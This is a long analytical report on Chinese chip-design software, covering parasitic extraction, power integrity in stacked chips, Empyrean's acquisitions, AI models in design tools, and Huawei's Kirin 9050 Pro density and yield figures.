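Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If a path has 16 equal wires and each wire's delay has an independent random error of 5%, the errors partly cancel, and the total wire delay is typically off by only 1.25%, or 1.5 picoseconds in this example. If all 16 wires are 5% too slow, the total is also 5% too slow. Factories therefore look at both the average and the spread of an extraction program's errors when deciding whether to accept it.

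### Does every gate get enough voltage?

A processor's gates draw current through a grid of supply wires, and these wires have resistance. By Ohm's law, a current of 10 amperes through 3 milliohms loses 30 millivolts. That is about 4% of a 0.7-volt supply, leaving 0.67 volts. The current also returns through the ground wires, and loses another 30 millivolts if their resistance is the same.

Lower voltage makes gates slower. A common approximation is

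gate delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^1.3

where Vt is the threshold voltage at which a transistor starts to switch on. If Vt is 0.3 volts, a fall from 0.7 to 0.67 volts slows the gates by about 6%. On the path above, this adds 11 picoseconds to the 180 that the gates take, which is more than the whole margin. A chip can therefore pass the timing check at its nominal voltage and still fail in use. Semiconductor Engineering lists timing delays and functional failures among the effects of too little current.

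In a static analysis, the program replaces each gate with its average current and calculates the voltage at every point of the grid. The voltage drops most at points far from the supply. Suppose four gates sit along one rail, each drawing 1 milliampere, with 2 ohms of wire before each gate. The first piece of wire carries the current for all four gates and the last carries it for only one, so the voltage drop at the last gate is 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 millivolts. A real grid has many millions of pieces of wire, connected in several layers, and the program must solve the equations for all of them together.

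Average current understates the worst voltage drop, because many gates switch just after the clock tick. Suppose the block that draws 10 amperes on average draws 30 for 50 picoseconds. If all of that current came through the 3 milliohms, the voltage would briefly drop by 90 millivolts. In practice, capacitors on the chip supply some of the charge. If they supply everything above the average, they deliver 20 amperes for those 50 picoseconds, or 1 nanocoulomb. With 50 nanofarads available, their voltage falls by 20 millivolts. Added to the 30 millivolts lost at the average current, this makes a total drop of about 50 millivolts. Dynamic analysis calculates such drops over time. It also has to include the inductance of the package, which resists sudden changes in current, for instance when an idle AI processor starts a large calculation.

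The result depends heavily on which gates the engineers assume will switch together. They can take the switching times from a simulation of real software, but no simulation covers every program a customer will run. They can also assume a statistical level of activity, but this may miss a rare, dangerous combination of switching gates.

Jiang, Li and Chen (2025) explain in *Voltus Insight AI 在高性能CPU核物理实现上的全流程应用* why newer processes make voltage drop worse. Supply wires get narrower and the resistance of vias rises steeply, while more gates switch at once in the same area. The three engineers, who work for Chinese chip companies, used Cadence's Voltus on a fast processor core. The software predicted where the voltage would drop too far, placed gates that use a lot of power accordingly and strengthened the grid. It repaired 96% of voltage problems, up from 66%, without harming timing or breaking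 the design rules. These are the engineers' own results on one design, but they show that power analysis is most useful when it can influence placement. If GloryBolt only reports problems at the end, another company's placement program has to fix them.

A power integrity check usually covers electromigration as well. This is the gradual movement of metal atoms under the force of flowing electrons, which can open a gap in a wire or push metal into its neighbour. A standard formula for the average lifetime of a wire is

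lifetime ∝ J⁻² × exp(Eₐ/kT)

where J is the current per unit of cross-section, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and Eₐ is the energy an atom needs to move. Doubling the current cuts the lifetime to a quarter. With a typical Eₐ of 0.9 electronvolts, a wire at 115°C lasts about half as long as one at 105°C. The analysis program compares the current in every wire and via with the factory's limits.

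Ifeng (凤凰网) and the other outlets that covered the November talk don't say whether GloryBolt does static, dynamic and electromigration analysis, although a sign-off tool for advanced processors would need all three.

### What a second tier adds

In a folded chip, the top metal layers of the two tiers face each other across the bond, so wires on one tier affect wires on the other. The toolmaker Xpeedic told the trade outlet 半导体产业纵横 that the bonding interface acts like an extra metal layer and directly affects the timing of critical paths. An extraction program that treats each tier separately would miss these effects.

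For a rough estimate of the error, suppose a 100-micrometre wire in the top metal is 0.36 micrometres wide and runs directly below a wire on the other tier, with 1 micrometre of oxide between them. The capacitance between the two wires is then about 1.2 femtofarads. If the lower wire's capacitance is 20 femtofarads without the upper wire, ignoring the upper wire causes an error of 6%, slightly more than in the timing example. Wires deeper in each tier would be less affected, since the metal above shields them.

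The copper contacts between the tiers also need a model that accounts for misalignment. At the largest misalignment Huawei allows, pads in the Kirin 2026 might overlap by only a third of their width, which would triple the resistance of the contact itself. The pads would also be closer to some neighbours and further from others.

The main difficulty with power is that one tier's current has to pass through the other tier. Suppose each tier draws 5 amperes. All the current enters through a shared part of the lower tier's supply network, which has a resistance of 2 milliohms. The upper tier's current then flows through another 3 milliohms in the bonds and the upper grid.

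| Analysis | Loss in shared part | Loss in upper part | Total loss at upper tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each tier alone, results added | 5 A × 2 mΩ = 10 mV | 5 A × 3 mΩ = 15 mV | 25 mV |
| Both tiers together | 10 A × 2 mΩ = 20 mV | 5 A × 3 mΩ = 15 mV | 35 mV |

If the limit is 30 millivolts, the chip passes both separate analyses even though it fails. The shared part carries current for both tiers, which neither analysis accounts for. The problem is worse in a dynamic analysis, because a burst of activity on one tier can lower the voltage on the other.

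Heat connects the two tasks. Bulk copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so wires in a tier that runs 20 degrees hotter than the engineers assumed have about 8% more resistance, or somewhat less if they are very narrow. The added resistance slows signals and makes the supply voltage drop further. Transistors also leak more current when hot, which produces more heat, so the program has to repeat the calculation until temperatures and currents stop changing. The tier further from the cooler is likely to be hotter, and its supply wires will also wear out sooner.

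Siemens' *Streamlining power integrity analysis for 3D IC designs* therefore recommends a single analysis of the whole stack, from the dies to the package. Siemens sells software for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the arithmetic above supports it.

网易 describes GloryBolt's method as "true 3D" sign-off with conservation of energy. 半导体产业纵横 reports that Huawei also names energy conservation as one of three main challenges for stacked chips by 2035, along with missing design tools and differences between wafers. In a power analysis, conservation means that the power supplied must equal the power used by the gates plus the power lost in the wires. In the example of 10 amperes and 3 milliohms, the supply delivers 7 watts, the gates use 6.7 and the wires turn 0.3 into heat. Across the bond, the current that leaves one tier must equal the current that enters the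 other. GloryBolt probably solves both tiers as one network, which would enforce this automatically, but the phrase could also refer to a combined analysis of power and heat.

### One design kit for several processes

An ordinary process design kit describes one factory process, so it has no data for a second wafer turned upside down on top of the first, or for the bond between them. Phlexing and Huawei began developing a "fused" kit (融合PDK) in 2024 to fill this gap. According to 网易, it connects multiple processes, scales and structures. Neither company has explained how in the published accounts, but the calculations above indicate what such a kit needs to contain.

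The kit has to cover different processes because the tiers of a stacked chip can be made with different ones. With three processes to choose from, designers could build nine combinations of upper and lower tier, and writing a separate kit for each would be slow. A better method would describe each process once, add a description of the bond and let the software combine them. The extraction tables are the hard part because they depend on what lies above and below each wire, which now includes metal from another process. The kit also needs to cover cases in which one wafer is faster or hotter than the other.

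The differences in scale are just as difficult to handle. The narrowest wires on a chip are tens of nanometres wide, Huawei's bonds are 1.5 micrometres apart, and the solder bumps under a package can be around 100 micrometres across. If a field solver divided a piece of the stack 1 millimetre square and 10 micrometres thick into 10-nanometre cubes, it would have to handle 10 trillion cubes. In practice, engineers calculate small details closely, then represent them in larger models by a few resistors and capacitors. A shared kit is a sensible source for these simplified models.

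"Structures" probably refers to the ways of joining silicon, such as folded logic, ordinary stacked dies and dies side by side in a package. A processor can combine all of them, with current flowing through each in turn.

The fused kit may be harder to reproduce than either program because several factories and packaging plants must supply confidential process data for it. Huawei, as a large customer, can ask them to cooperate in a way that a small software company can't. But the kit is only as reliable as its measurements, and no factory has publicly confirmed that it uses or supports the kit.

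### Certifications and measured results

The only published claim that GloryEX is certified comes from a weak source, ALLPCB, a website that sells circuit boards. It says GloryEX has passed certification by "major foundries" for FinFET processes, but doesn't name the foundries or the nodes. FinFETs are transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, and factories have used them in processes from 22 nanometres down to 3. The certification could therefore apply to a 14-nanometre process that China has had for years or to a much more advanced one.

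| Program | Task | Published certification | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloryEX | Extraction | FinFET processes at unnamed factories | ALLPCB |
| GloryBolt | Power integrity | None in the November accounts | – |
| Cadence Quantus FS | Extraction with a field solver | Samsung SF4, SF3E and SF3, of the 4- and 3-nanometre generations | Cadence |
| Cadence Voltus-XFi | Power integrity of custom circuits | Samsung 5-nanometre process | eeNews Europe |
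| Synopsys Totem-SC | Voltage drop and electromigration | Samsung 4-nanometre and second-generation 2-nanometre class | Design & Reuse |

The foreign certifications are much more specific. Cadence (2023) announced in January that Samsung had tested Quantus FS on the resistance and capacitance of wires, variation in via resistance, and the difference between drawn and printed shapes. Both the average error and the spread were below Samsung's limits. Cadence did not give the figures, but the limits were set by Samsung, whose own reputation was at stake. eeNews Europe's *Samsung Foundry certifies custom power tool for 5nm* covers the certification of Voltus-XFi, and Design & Reuse reported that of Totem-SC in 2026. Totem belongs to the same family of former Ansys products as RedHawk, GloryBolt's direct competitor.

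Foreign suppliers also have results from real chips. Cadence (2023) reported in December that Samsung had used Quantus and the timing program Tempus on a 5-nanometre network chip with 120 million placed cells and other components. Samsung released the design for manufacture, and Cadence said Samsung was twice as productive as with its earlier method. This figure comes from the supplier, concerns a satisfied customer, and measures engineers' time more than accuracy.

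Their lead is less clear on stacked chips. In May 2026, Synopsys (2026) wrote that it was still validating its 3DIC Compiler, which has built-in checks for power and other physical effects, on a Samsung test chip with direct copper bonds. Design & Reuse reported that the validation was complete. Synopsys says StarRC already supports extraction for stacked chips, but that doesn't show it is accurate on logic split between tiers at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres. Huawei and Phlexing could have more experience with that problem than Synopsys, even if their tools are weaker on ordinary chips.

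The evidence that GloryEX and GloryBolt are in use is indirect. GloryBolt won a "golden reputation" prize at the 2026 China Chip awards, which rewards market results and users' opinions, according to 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026). At the same industry event in September, Huawei's semiconductor information chief, Diao Yanqiu, presented a list of the Chinese tools in "τ EDA V0.1", which Huawei had used on its first LogicFolding chip project. The list extends to sign-off, so GloryEX and GloryBolt are obvious candidates for extraction and power, but 紫牛新闻 names only two of the UniVista programs on it.

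None of the November accounts gives an error, a running time or a maximum design size for either Phlexing program. *A Probability-Based Parasitic Extraction Algorithm for Global-Routed VLSI Designs*, a Chinese journal paper on quick estimates before detailed routing, does report accuracy and speed for its method, which was tested on industrial circuits at 28 and 7 nanometres. The results correlate strongly with those of Cadence's Innovus, and the method runs 21.6% faster. The researchers made this comparison themselves, and it shows only that the two programs agree.

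Measurements on silicon would be more convincing. A factory can build a ring of gates and long wires that switches continuously, measure its frequency and compare the delay with the predicted delay. If some of the wires crossed the bond, the same test would show how well GloryEX handles two tiers. Sensors on a working chip could check the voltages GloryBolt predicts. Huawei is one of the few companies that could run these tests on folded logic, because it has the chips.

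## Which other design steps can Chinese tools perform, and where do they fall short?

Chinese companies now sell at least one program for each main step of chip design. Their tools are closest to foreign rivals in analogue circuits but clearly trail in placement and routing, which strongly affects how fast a large processor runs.

The table gives prominent examples of Chinese tools, which are not necessarily part of Tau EDA. Press reports place only Phlexing's tools and two UniVista programs in Huawei's toolchain.

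| Step | Chinese makers and programs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | X-Epic, UniVista | Synopsys and Cadence together hold about 90% of the market |
| Emulation | HyperSilicon, S2C | Empyrean, which owns shares in both, calls this step a weakness |
| Synthesis | Giga Design Automation (RocSyn) | Synopsys has about 85% on advanced processes |
| Late logic changes | Easy-Logic (Easylogic ECO) | Changes an existing netlist but cannot replace synthesis |
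| Placement and routing | X-Times (AmazeSys) | Chinese tools trail foreign ones, as Empyrean concedes |
| Timing analysis | Giga Design Automation (ChimeTime) | Synopsys has more than 90% on advanced processes |
| Physical verification | Empyrean (Argus) | TSMC, Samsung and Intel require Siemens's Calibre |
| Analogue design | Empyrean, Primarius | Smallest gap |
| Stacked chips | Empyrean (Argus 3DIC), UniVista (3DIC Designer) | Few published results from finished chips |

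Liu Weiping, Empyrean's chairman, gave a more flattering count in China Securities Journal's *后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径* (2026). He said that taking a chip from design to packaging and testing requires about 60 core tools, and that Empyrean has mature versions of 80% of them. That leaves about a dozen gaps. But a count gives a file viewer the same weight as a router, and nobody can finish a processor without a router. Empyrean's product range is more informative. *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技* (张, 2026) lists complete flows for analogue, memory, radio-frequency and flat-panel circuits, but only a set of tools for digital circuits.

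It is harder to find out which manufacturing processes the tools can handle. Simulating Verilog code doesn't depend on the factory, but every later step does. Among the products in Empyrean's autumn deals, press reports give a process only for Easylogic ECO, which supports 5 nanometres according to 证券时报网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the program changes logic, which requires knowing which gates a factory offers but can largely be done without exact wire data. The report also doesn't name a factory that qualified the program. For the other tools, the best guide is still the survey that 吴 and 胡 cited in 2025, in which Chinese tools generally reached 14 nanometres and a few reached 7.

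### Simulation and emulation

Software can simulate a small block of a chip quickly enough, but a whole processor takes far too long. A 3 GHz processor goes through 30 billion clock ticks in its first 10 seconds of running software. A simulator that handles 1,000 ticks a second would need almost a year to reproduce them. Engineers can instead use an emulator, a machine that temporarily takes on the logic of the new design, often using programmable chips. At a million ticks a second, it would finish in a little over eight hours.

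X-Epic and UniVista both sell verification software, and X-Epic has adapted its programs to Huawei's servers. Chinese verification tools are weaker in emulation. On 13 October 2026 Empyrean announced that it would put 150 million yuan and its 7.78% stake in S2C into HyperSilicon, another maker of verification hardware, as 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026) reported. Empyrean wants S2C and HyperSilicon to merge. A merger would bring their engineers together, but many verification machines would still need large programmable chips, a market that American companies lead.

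### From code to layout

Easy-Logic's program helps engineers fix errors they discover late. For example, engineers may have already placed and routed a million-gate block when they learn that a signal should switch on only if a third condition also holds. If they correct the Verilog code and run synthesis again, they may get a very different netlist and have to place and route the block again. A logic change tool instead compares the old netlist with the corrected code and searches for the smallest patch that gives the right behaviour. In this case, one extra AND gate might be enough, and the other gates could stay where they are. After tape-out, a small patch may also fit into the chip's spare gates.

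Nearly a hundred chip designers use Easy-Logic's tools, which suggests that Chinese software is strong in the work those tools do, but they don't fill the need for a synthesis program. Giga Design Automation's RocSyn is one Chinese candidate for that step. Engineers have to judge a synthesis program by the finished layout, because a compact netlist can still need more wires than a router can fit.

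X-Times (芯行纪) covers most of the physical design work. According to 陈, its AmazeSys is the first placement and routing program that a Chinese company developed entirely on its own. X-Times also sells programs for arranging the large blocks, improving placement with machine learning, making late repairs and fixing design rule violations. Empyrean describes X-Times as a close partner of China's main chip factories, which should give it earlier access to their design kits than a start-up would normally get.

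Empyrean does not say how far AmazeSys or other Chinese routers lag behind. Even small weaknesses would matter, because they compound from one design step to the next. If synthesis, placement, routing and an overcautious timing check each made a chip 3% slower, the chip would be 11.5% slower overall. Designers could make up some of that with newer manufacturing processes, but Huawei has limited access to those as well.

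### Final checks and analogue circuits

A timing analyser or design rule checker has to give results that a factory accepts, but it doesn't have to produce a better chip than its rival. Huawei may find this checking step easier than TSMC's customers, who need Calibre, because a Chinese factory that makes Huawei's chips can decide which checker to trust and has its own reasons to want a domestic one.

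Analogue design suits Chinese toolmakers better. An analogue circuit may have only a few thousand transistors, and engineers arrange many of them by hand, so the software doesn't have to find good positions for millions of gates. Engineers mainly need an accurate circuit simulator and a good layout editor. Liu calls Empyrean's analogue, radio-frequency and memory tools world-class. He is describing his own products, but Chinese companies have sold analogue tools longer than any other kind. Huawei needs such tools even for digital processors, to design the standard cells, the memory blocks and the circuits that drive the pins.

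Two other listed companies, Primarius and Semitronix, make tools more closely tied to manufacturing. Primarius builds circuit simulators and the transistor models that such simulators rely on. Semitronix makes test structures and the software that analyses them to find out why chips fail. Digital Today reported that Wu Mingyuan, an analyst at Huachuang Securities, expects both companies and Empyrean to benefit from the Tau law. He argues that companies with access to manufacturing data and experience working with factories have the advantage. China's three listed toolmakers had combined revenue of about $308 million in 2025, or 1.8% of the world market.

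### Argus and the Tau law

Chinese toolmakers responded quickly to the Tau law, partly because some of the products already existed. A Peking University team presented its prototype for stacked chips the day after He Tingbo's keynote on 25 May. Empyrean described its new checking platform, Argus 3DIC, in a reply to investors dated the same day as the keynote, according to gmt8press' *Newly launched first Argus 3DIC physical verification platform* (2026). It can hardly have developed the platform in response to a speech given that day, although it may have known of Huawei's plans. Empyrean later called stacked chips "a key carrier" for the law, Cao reported.

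In that reply, Empyrean says Argus 3DIC fully supports 2.5D packaging, where dies sit side by side on a shared base, and 3D packaging, where they are stacked. In both cases, designers usually know which circuits are on which die before starting the layout. LogicFolding instead splits single blocks between dies. Empyrean has not said in the published accounts whether Argus can check the Kirin 2026's 50 million bonds.

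Siemens already has a similar tool, Calibre 3DStack. The company's *Physical Verification of 3D ICs with Calibre 3DStack* explains that it checks the positions and spacing of the contacts between dies, and whether each connection reaches the right pin. Argus therefore gives Huawei a domestic version of an existing kind of tool, which is valuable to a company that cannot buy Calibre but doesn't give Huawei a lead over Siemens' customers.

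For folded chips, Liu wants all tools to work from one fully unified database, with no upper limit on design size. He says in his interview that Empyrean has unified the data beneath its own products and that several customers have taped out stacked chips using its tools. He didn't name the customers or say whether any of the chips had folded logic. A summary of broker research in CFi's *华大九天参股芯行纪 补齐布线EDA卡点加速国产替代* (2026) credits Empyrean with four products for the Tau law: joint optimisation by several tools, physical verification in 3D, simulation across dies, and system-level checks. The list doesn't include placement and routing.

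### The estimate of four to five years

The most quoted forecast for 3D design software comes from ICwise, a Chinese semiconductor research firm. In June 2026 it estimated that the tools would need at least four to five years to meet the standard for mass production, which means mid-2030 at the earliest.

ICwise's estimate was about tools for three-dimensional chips. These tools must place and route several layers at once, analyse the power supply between layers and check timing across them. ICwise made no such claim about tools for ordinary flat chips, though news reports can easily make the estimate sound as if it applies to all Chinese design software. It also applied the estimate to research teams worldwide and described them all as being at an early stage, so a Chinese company that needs five years is not necessarily five years behind Synopsys.

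ICwise's forecast seems to conflict with Huawei's progress, because Huawei folded parts of the Kirin 2026 with preliminary internal tools. The two are compatible if ICwise meant software that other companies can buy and use without help from Huawei's engineers. A small expert team can finish one chip with scripts and manual corrections, but a commercial product has to work on designs its developers have never seen. If ICwise also meant internal tools for selected paths, the forecast was too pessimistic.

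Liu separately expects the Chinese industry as a whole to achieve a complete domestic flow that works well on mainstream processes within three to five years, and its share of the home market to rise from 20% to at least half. His company would profit if customers believed this forecast. Because the forecast is about mainstream processes, he could be right even if folded chips still required special tools.

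### Has Empyrean bought what it lacks?

Empyrean announced three deals within 25 days in autumn 2026. The deals target verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, according to *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026).

| Announced | Company | Gap | Empyrean's stake afterwards | Status at announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
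| 8 October | X-Times | Placement and routing | 6.90% | Agreement signed; payment in three instalments |
| 13 October | HyperSilicon | Emulation | 15.72%, direct and indirect | Planned, with a merger with S2C to follow |
| 1 November | Easy-Logic | Late logic changes and optimisation | 73.87% | Board approved; agreement not yet signed |

Only the Easy-Logic deal would give Empyrean control. Empyrean would pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for 50.4% of the shares, on top of those it already has. This values Easy-Logic at about 435 million yuan, or 13 times its 2025 revenue, although Easy-Logic lost 19 million yuan that year. In its filing, Empyrean cites the Tau law as one reason for the purchase and writes that Easy-Logic's technology will help bring folded chips to market. Empyrean would also gain a complete research team whose members have won international competitions in chip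 design algorithms.

Empyrean's 6.90% stake in X-Times does not let it decide what the company develops, and the public terms do not give it exclusive rights to the software. Sina Finance's *华大九天的EDA拼图：资本能否买来技术自主？* (2026) makes this criticism at length. Empyrean also holds 7.13% of 亿方联创, which develops placement and routing tools too. These small stakes do not give Empyrean a router that works with its other products. To build one, the companies would have to open their interfaces, license code to each other and agree on when to release new versions. X-Times may prefer to stay independent so that it can also sell to Empyrean's rivals.

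Empyrean's influence through investment funds is weaker still. It committed 100 million yuan to a design software fund in 2024, but it appoints only one of the five investment committee members. Deals need four votes, so its member cannot block one alone. Empyrean is buying its X-Times stake from the fund's manager for about 16.08 yuan per share, 27% more than the price agreed for other X-Times shares in July. Different terms may explain the gap, but buyers are willing to pay for one of the few domestic routing tools.

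The deals also conflict with Liu's demand for one unified database. Empyrean spent years unifying the data beneath its own tools, but each company it buys has its own data structures. Until Empyrean's engineers rebuild the acquired programs, they have to pass files between tools, the same problem Huawei says it has been solving in Tau EDA.

Empyrean had earlier tried to buy Xpeedic, which makes simulation software for packages and stacked chips. It announced the deal in March 2025 and dropped it that July, according to a news list on DoNews. Xpeedic remains a separate supplier. As of early November 2026, Empyrean had found a company for each of its main gaps in digital design tools, but it had not yet closed any of them with its own product.

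### A small industry with a demanding customer

Money and staff limit even Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier. In 2025 it spent 65% of its revenue on research and development, but that was only 859 million yuan (about $129 million at the November 2026 exchange rate), less than 2% of Synopsys's revenue. If it developed all 60 core tools itself, its 1,128 research and technical staff would average 19 per tool. Buying other companies is a reasonable response, but the industry still has many suppliers that duplicate some tools and lack the people to finish others.

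State subsidies let Empyrean keep spending on tools that do not yet pay for themselves, though subsidies cannot replace customers who report errors. The company made a net profit of 26.9 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after receiving 53 million yuan in government subsidies. Without subsidies and other one-off items, it would have lost 31 million yuan.

Chinese toolmakers have many chip designs on which to test their tools. Liu says Empyrean has more than 700 customers, who used its tools to develop over 4,000 kinds of chips in 2025. But toolmakers learn less about routing from a thousand simple chips than from one large processor. Liu also says Empyrean's design kits cover more than 70% of the process generations at Chinese factories. That percentage counts an old process for power chips the same as the most advanced one. If the processes without kits include the newest ones,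 the percentage is a poor measure of how well Empyrean can meet Huawei's needs.

Huawei can help Chinese toolmakers more than any subsidy can. It has difficult designs, expert engineers and no legal alternative, so it will put up with faults that would send other customers back to Synopsys. Han Chaoyang, a vice president at the Chinese AI chip company ListenAI, said Huawei could not solve the problem alone and the whole supply chain would have to cooperate. A toolmaker that spends its time on one customer's special requests may also end up with a product that suits nobody else. Empyrean's software sales fell by 1.6% in 2025, while its income from technical services rose by 75%. That may be a normal stage in getting customers to adopt new tools, but increasing service revenue requires more staff.

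Stacked chips give Chinese companies a better chance than flat ones, because the established suppliers have had less time to perfect their tools. Wang's *Navigating the challenges of Physical Verification in 3DICs* describes how stacked dies from several factories strain traditional software at the American chip company Marvell, which had to develop new methods for its final checks. But Cadence was already learning from stacked-chip projects in 2022, four years before the Tau law. In *基于HITOC DK与3DIC Integrity的3DIC芯片物理设计*, 徐 and 王 (2022) used a Cadence program to lay out a chip with logic on two bonded dies for the Chinese company ICLeague. Compared with a flat version, the stacked chip ran at a 12% higher frequency, took up 11.2% less area and used 2.5% less power. The process was far from automatic, because the engineers had to improve the way the program divided the circuit and arranged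 the bonds.

### AI models in design tools

The established suppliers are now training AI models to operate their programs. Cadence introduced a family of such models, Maestro, on 26 October 2026. An AI agent breaks a goal, such as a faster circuit block, into tasks and gives each to a Maestro model or a general-purpose model. The models run Cadence's design tools, and the company's analysis programs check the results. Cadence then uses those results to train the models further (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models*).

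Cadence reports that Maestro achieves up to 30% higher quality than a general-purpose model and uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, up to five times more efficiently. Hsiao, citing Tom's Hardware, adds that the comparison is with the open-source model from which Cadence built Maestro, which Cadence declined to name. The figures therefore measure what Cadence's training added and don't show that Maestro beats the best general models. Selected customers were due to get the first models in the fourth quarter of 2026.

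Synopsys is developing a specialised model with OpenAI, which will host it. Siemens agreed in July to buy Precision Innovations, an American company whose software uses AI to compare thousands of possible designs at an early stage. 凤凰网 reported that the company's products build on OpenROAD, the free design flow. Chinese companies can also use OpenROAD's code, and they can start from open-source language models as Cadence did. But they cannot download the experience stored in Cadence's tools or the results those tools produce during training.

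Chinese toolmakers are also turning to AI. Six of the 11 new tools that Empyrean released in 2025 use AI for custom circuits, and the company is working on a flow that uses several cooperating agents. In a talk summarised in HKUST's *The AI Accelerator Ecosystem*, Ding Weibin of X-Times described a shift from conventional layout software to AI-driven automation, with better results for customers. Liu sees two obstacles: design companies and factories keep the necessary training data apart, and both developing and using such agents take a lot of computing power. He expects agents to take over design and optimisation, while sign-off programs keep their present form and people continue to judge the results. If he is right, Huawei will still have to build accurate extraction, timing and power tools, because the agents will depend on them.

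Chinese designers who are not on the Entity List can still buy ordinary software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, though their suppliers need a licence for certain advanced work. It is less clear whether they will get the new models. Cadence's customers can run Maestro on their own computers, so selling it to China would be technically simple if the rules allow it. A model on OpenAI's servers would be harder to reach because OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China. Whether or not they get the new models, many of these designers will choose a better foreign router over a Chinese one. Huawei cannot buy the models or the ordinary tools unless its suppliers obtain a licence.

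## What do Huawei's chips show so far?

Huawei has sold phones with a folded processor since September 2026, so outsiders can now check some of its claims. The chip works and uses clearly less power than its predecessor. But Huawei's density figure counts only the area of the chip seen from above, and most of the power saving comes from lower voltage.

### Is the Kirin 2026 the Kirin 9050 Pro?

He Tingbo wrote about the "Kirin 2026" before the product had a public name, and IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) identifies it as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei unveiled that chip on 7 September with the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone (TechNode, 2026), and later used it in the Mate 90 Pro Max and Mate 90 RS. The technical data reported under the two names also match: a bond pitch of 1.5 micrometres, about 50 million bonds and a top clock speed 12.7% above the predecessor's 2.75 GHz, or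 3.1 GHz.

Huawei's performance claims have different baselines. At the launch it said the new phone was 42% faster overall, but TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) shows that the comparison was with an older phone and its Kirin 9020. He Tingbo's papers use the Kirin 9030 Pro, the flat chip that came directly before. Against that chip, Huawei claims 25% more processor performance and 40% more graphics performance, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*

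### Two ways to count density

Huawei says the Kirin 9030 Pro has about 155 million transistors per square millimetre and the new chip about 238 million. He Tingbo calls this a 55% gain, but the increase between the two figures is 53.5%. Rounding the densities to the nearest million cannot explain the difference, because even an increase from 154.5 to 238.5 million would be only 54.4%. She may have rounded the percentage. 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reports that Huawei gave the gain as 53.5% when it described the chip in November.

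These figures are transistors per square millimetre of footprint, and the new chip stacks two dies in that footprint. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed both dies. Each measures 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or 120.65 square millimetres, so the chip contains about 241 square millimetres of silicon. Its 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint are therefore equivalent to 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, 23% less than in its single-layer predecessor.

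A teardown by the Chinese reviewers Geekerwan suggests some reasons. They had a laboratory slice the chip open and counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the empty zones around these vias take up about 8% of the lower die. Geekerwan also concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the upper die on its newest process, N+3, and the lower die on the older N+2. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this. If Geekerwan is right, He Tingbo's description of the gain as coming "at a fixed device node" fits only the upper die, though Huawei used no newer process either way.

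Phone designers care about footprint because space on the circuit board is scarce, but the factory's costs depend on the amount of silicon. SemiAnalysis measured the Kirin 9030 Pro at about 140 square millimetres, so the folded chip has a 14% smaller footprint but uses 72% more silicon. The 37.5% reduction in area that He Tingbo reported in July matches the figure for the processor core, not the whole chip. Huawei evidently used most of the space it saved for additional circuits.

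Huawei's baseline of 155 million transistors per square millimetre is also open to question. SemiAnalysis estimated the density of N+3 at only about 113 million, according to Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030 Pro teardown reveals China's new playbook for advanced chipmaking*. The two may have counted differently. Analysts often calculate a process's density from a standard mix of logic gates, whereas a count for a real chip can include memory cells, which are more compact. The percentage gain still holds if Huawei counted both of its chips in the same way, but comparing its absolute figures with another manufacturer's is unreliable.

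### Cost and yield

A simple model shows what the second layer does to the cost. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of silicon and D is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish D, so the table uses an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre. It also allows for the incomplete dies at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer.

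| | Kirin 9030 Pro, flat | Kirin 9050 Pro, folded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon per chip | 140 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 449 | 525 |
| Wafers per batch of chips | 1 | 2 |
| Chips without a defect | 76% | 62% |
| Good chips per wafer processed | 339 | 162 |

On these assumptions, each good folded chip takes about twice as much wafer processing, not counting bonding. The 62% yield is the same as a single flat die of 241 square millimetres would have. Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it cannot raise the yield by joining only dies that have passed testing.

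The real penalty is probably smaller. An older process costs less per wafer and tends to have fewer defects, and memory is easy to repair because designers can include spare rows to replace any that fail. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that the Kirin 2026's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's. In the example, that would require a yield of at least 87% on each of the two wafers. This is possible with enough spare circuits, but Huawei has published no yield figures. In October Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, said only that the company would keep improving yield with its partners.

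IT之家 cites an online commentator who suspects yield is still low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. That is weak evidence, since phone companies also reserve new chips for expensive models to help sell those models.

### Density equal to 1.4 nanometres by 2031

Huawei's forecast for 2031 depends on the same way of counting. Its target is more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre and a clock speed of 5 GHz, according to Wccftech. Density would have to grow by about 11% a year to get from 238 million to 400 million.

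Huawei could reach the forecast density without making any transistor smaller. At today's 119 million per tier, three tiers would give 357 million and four would give 476 million. With three tiers, each would have to be only 12% denser than now to meet the forecast. The forecast is therefore more plausible than it first sounds, at least as engineering. The problem is cost, because adding tiers leaves fewer chips without a defect. In the yield example, 48% of chips would have no defect with three tiers of the present size, and 38% with four.

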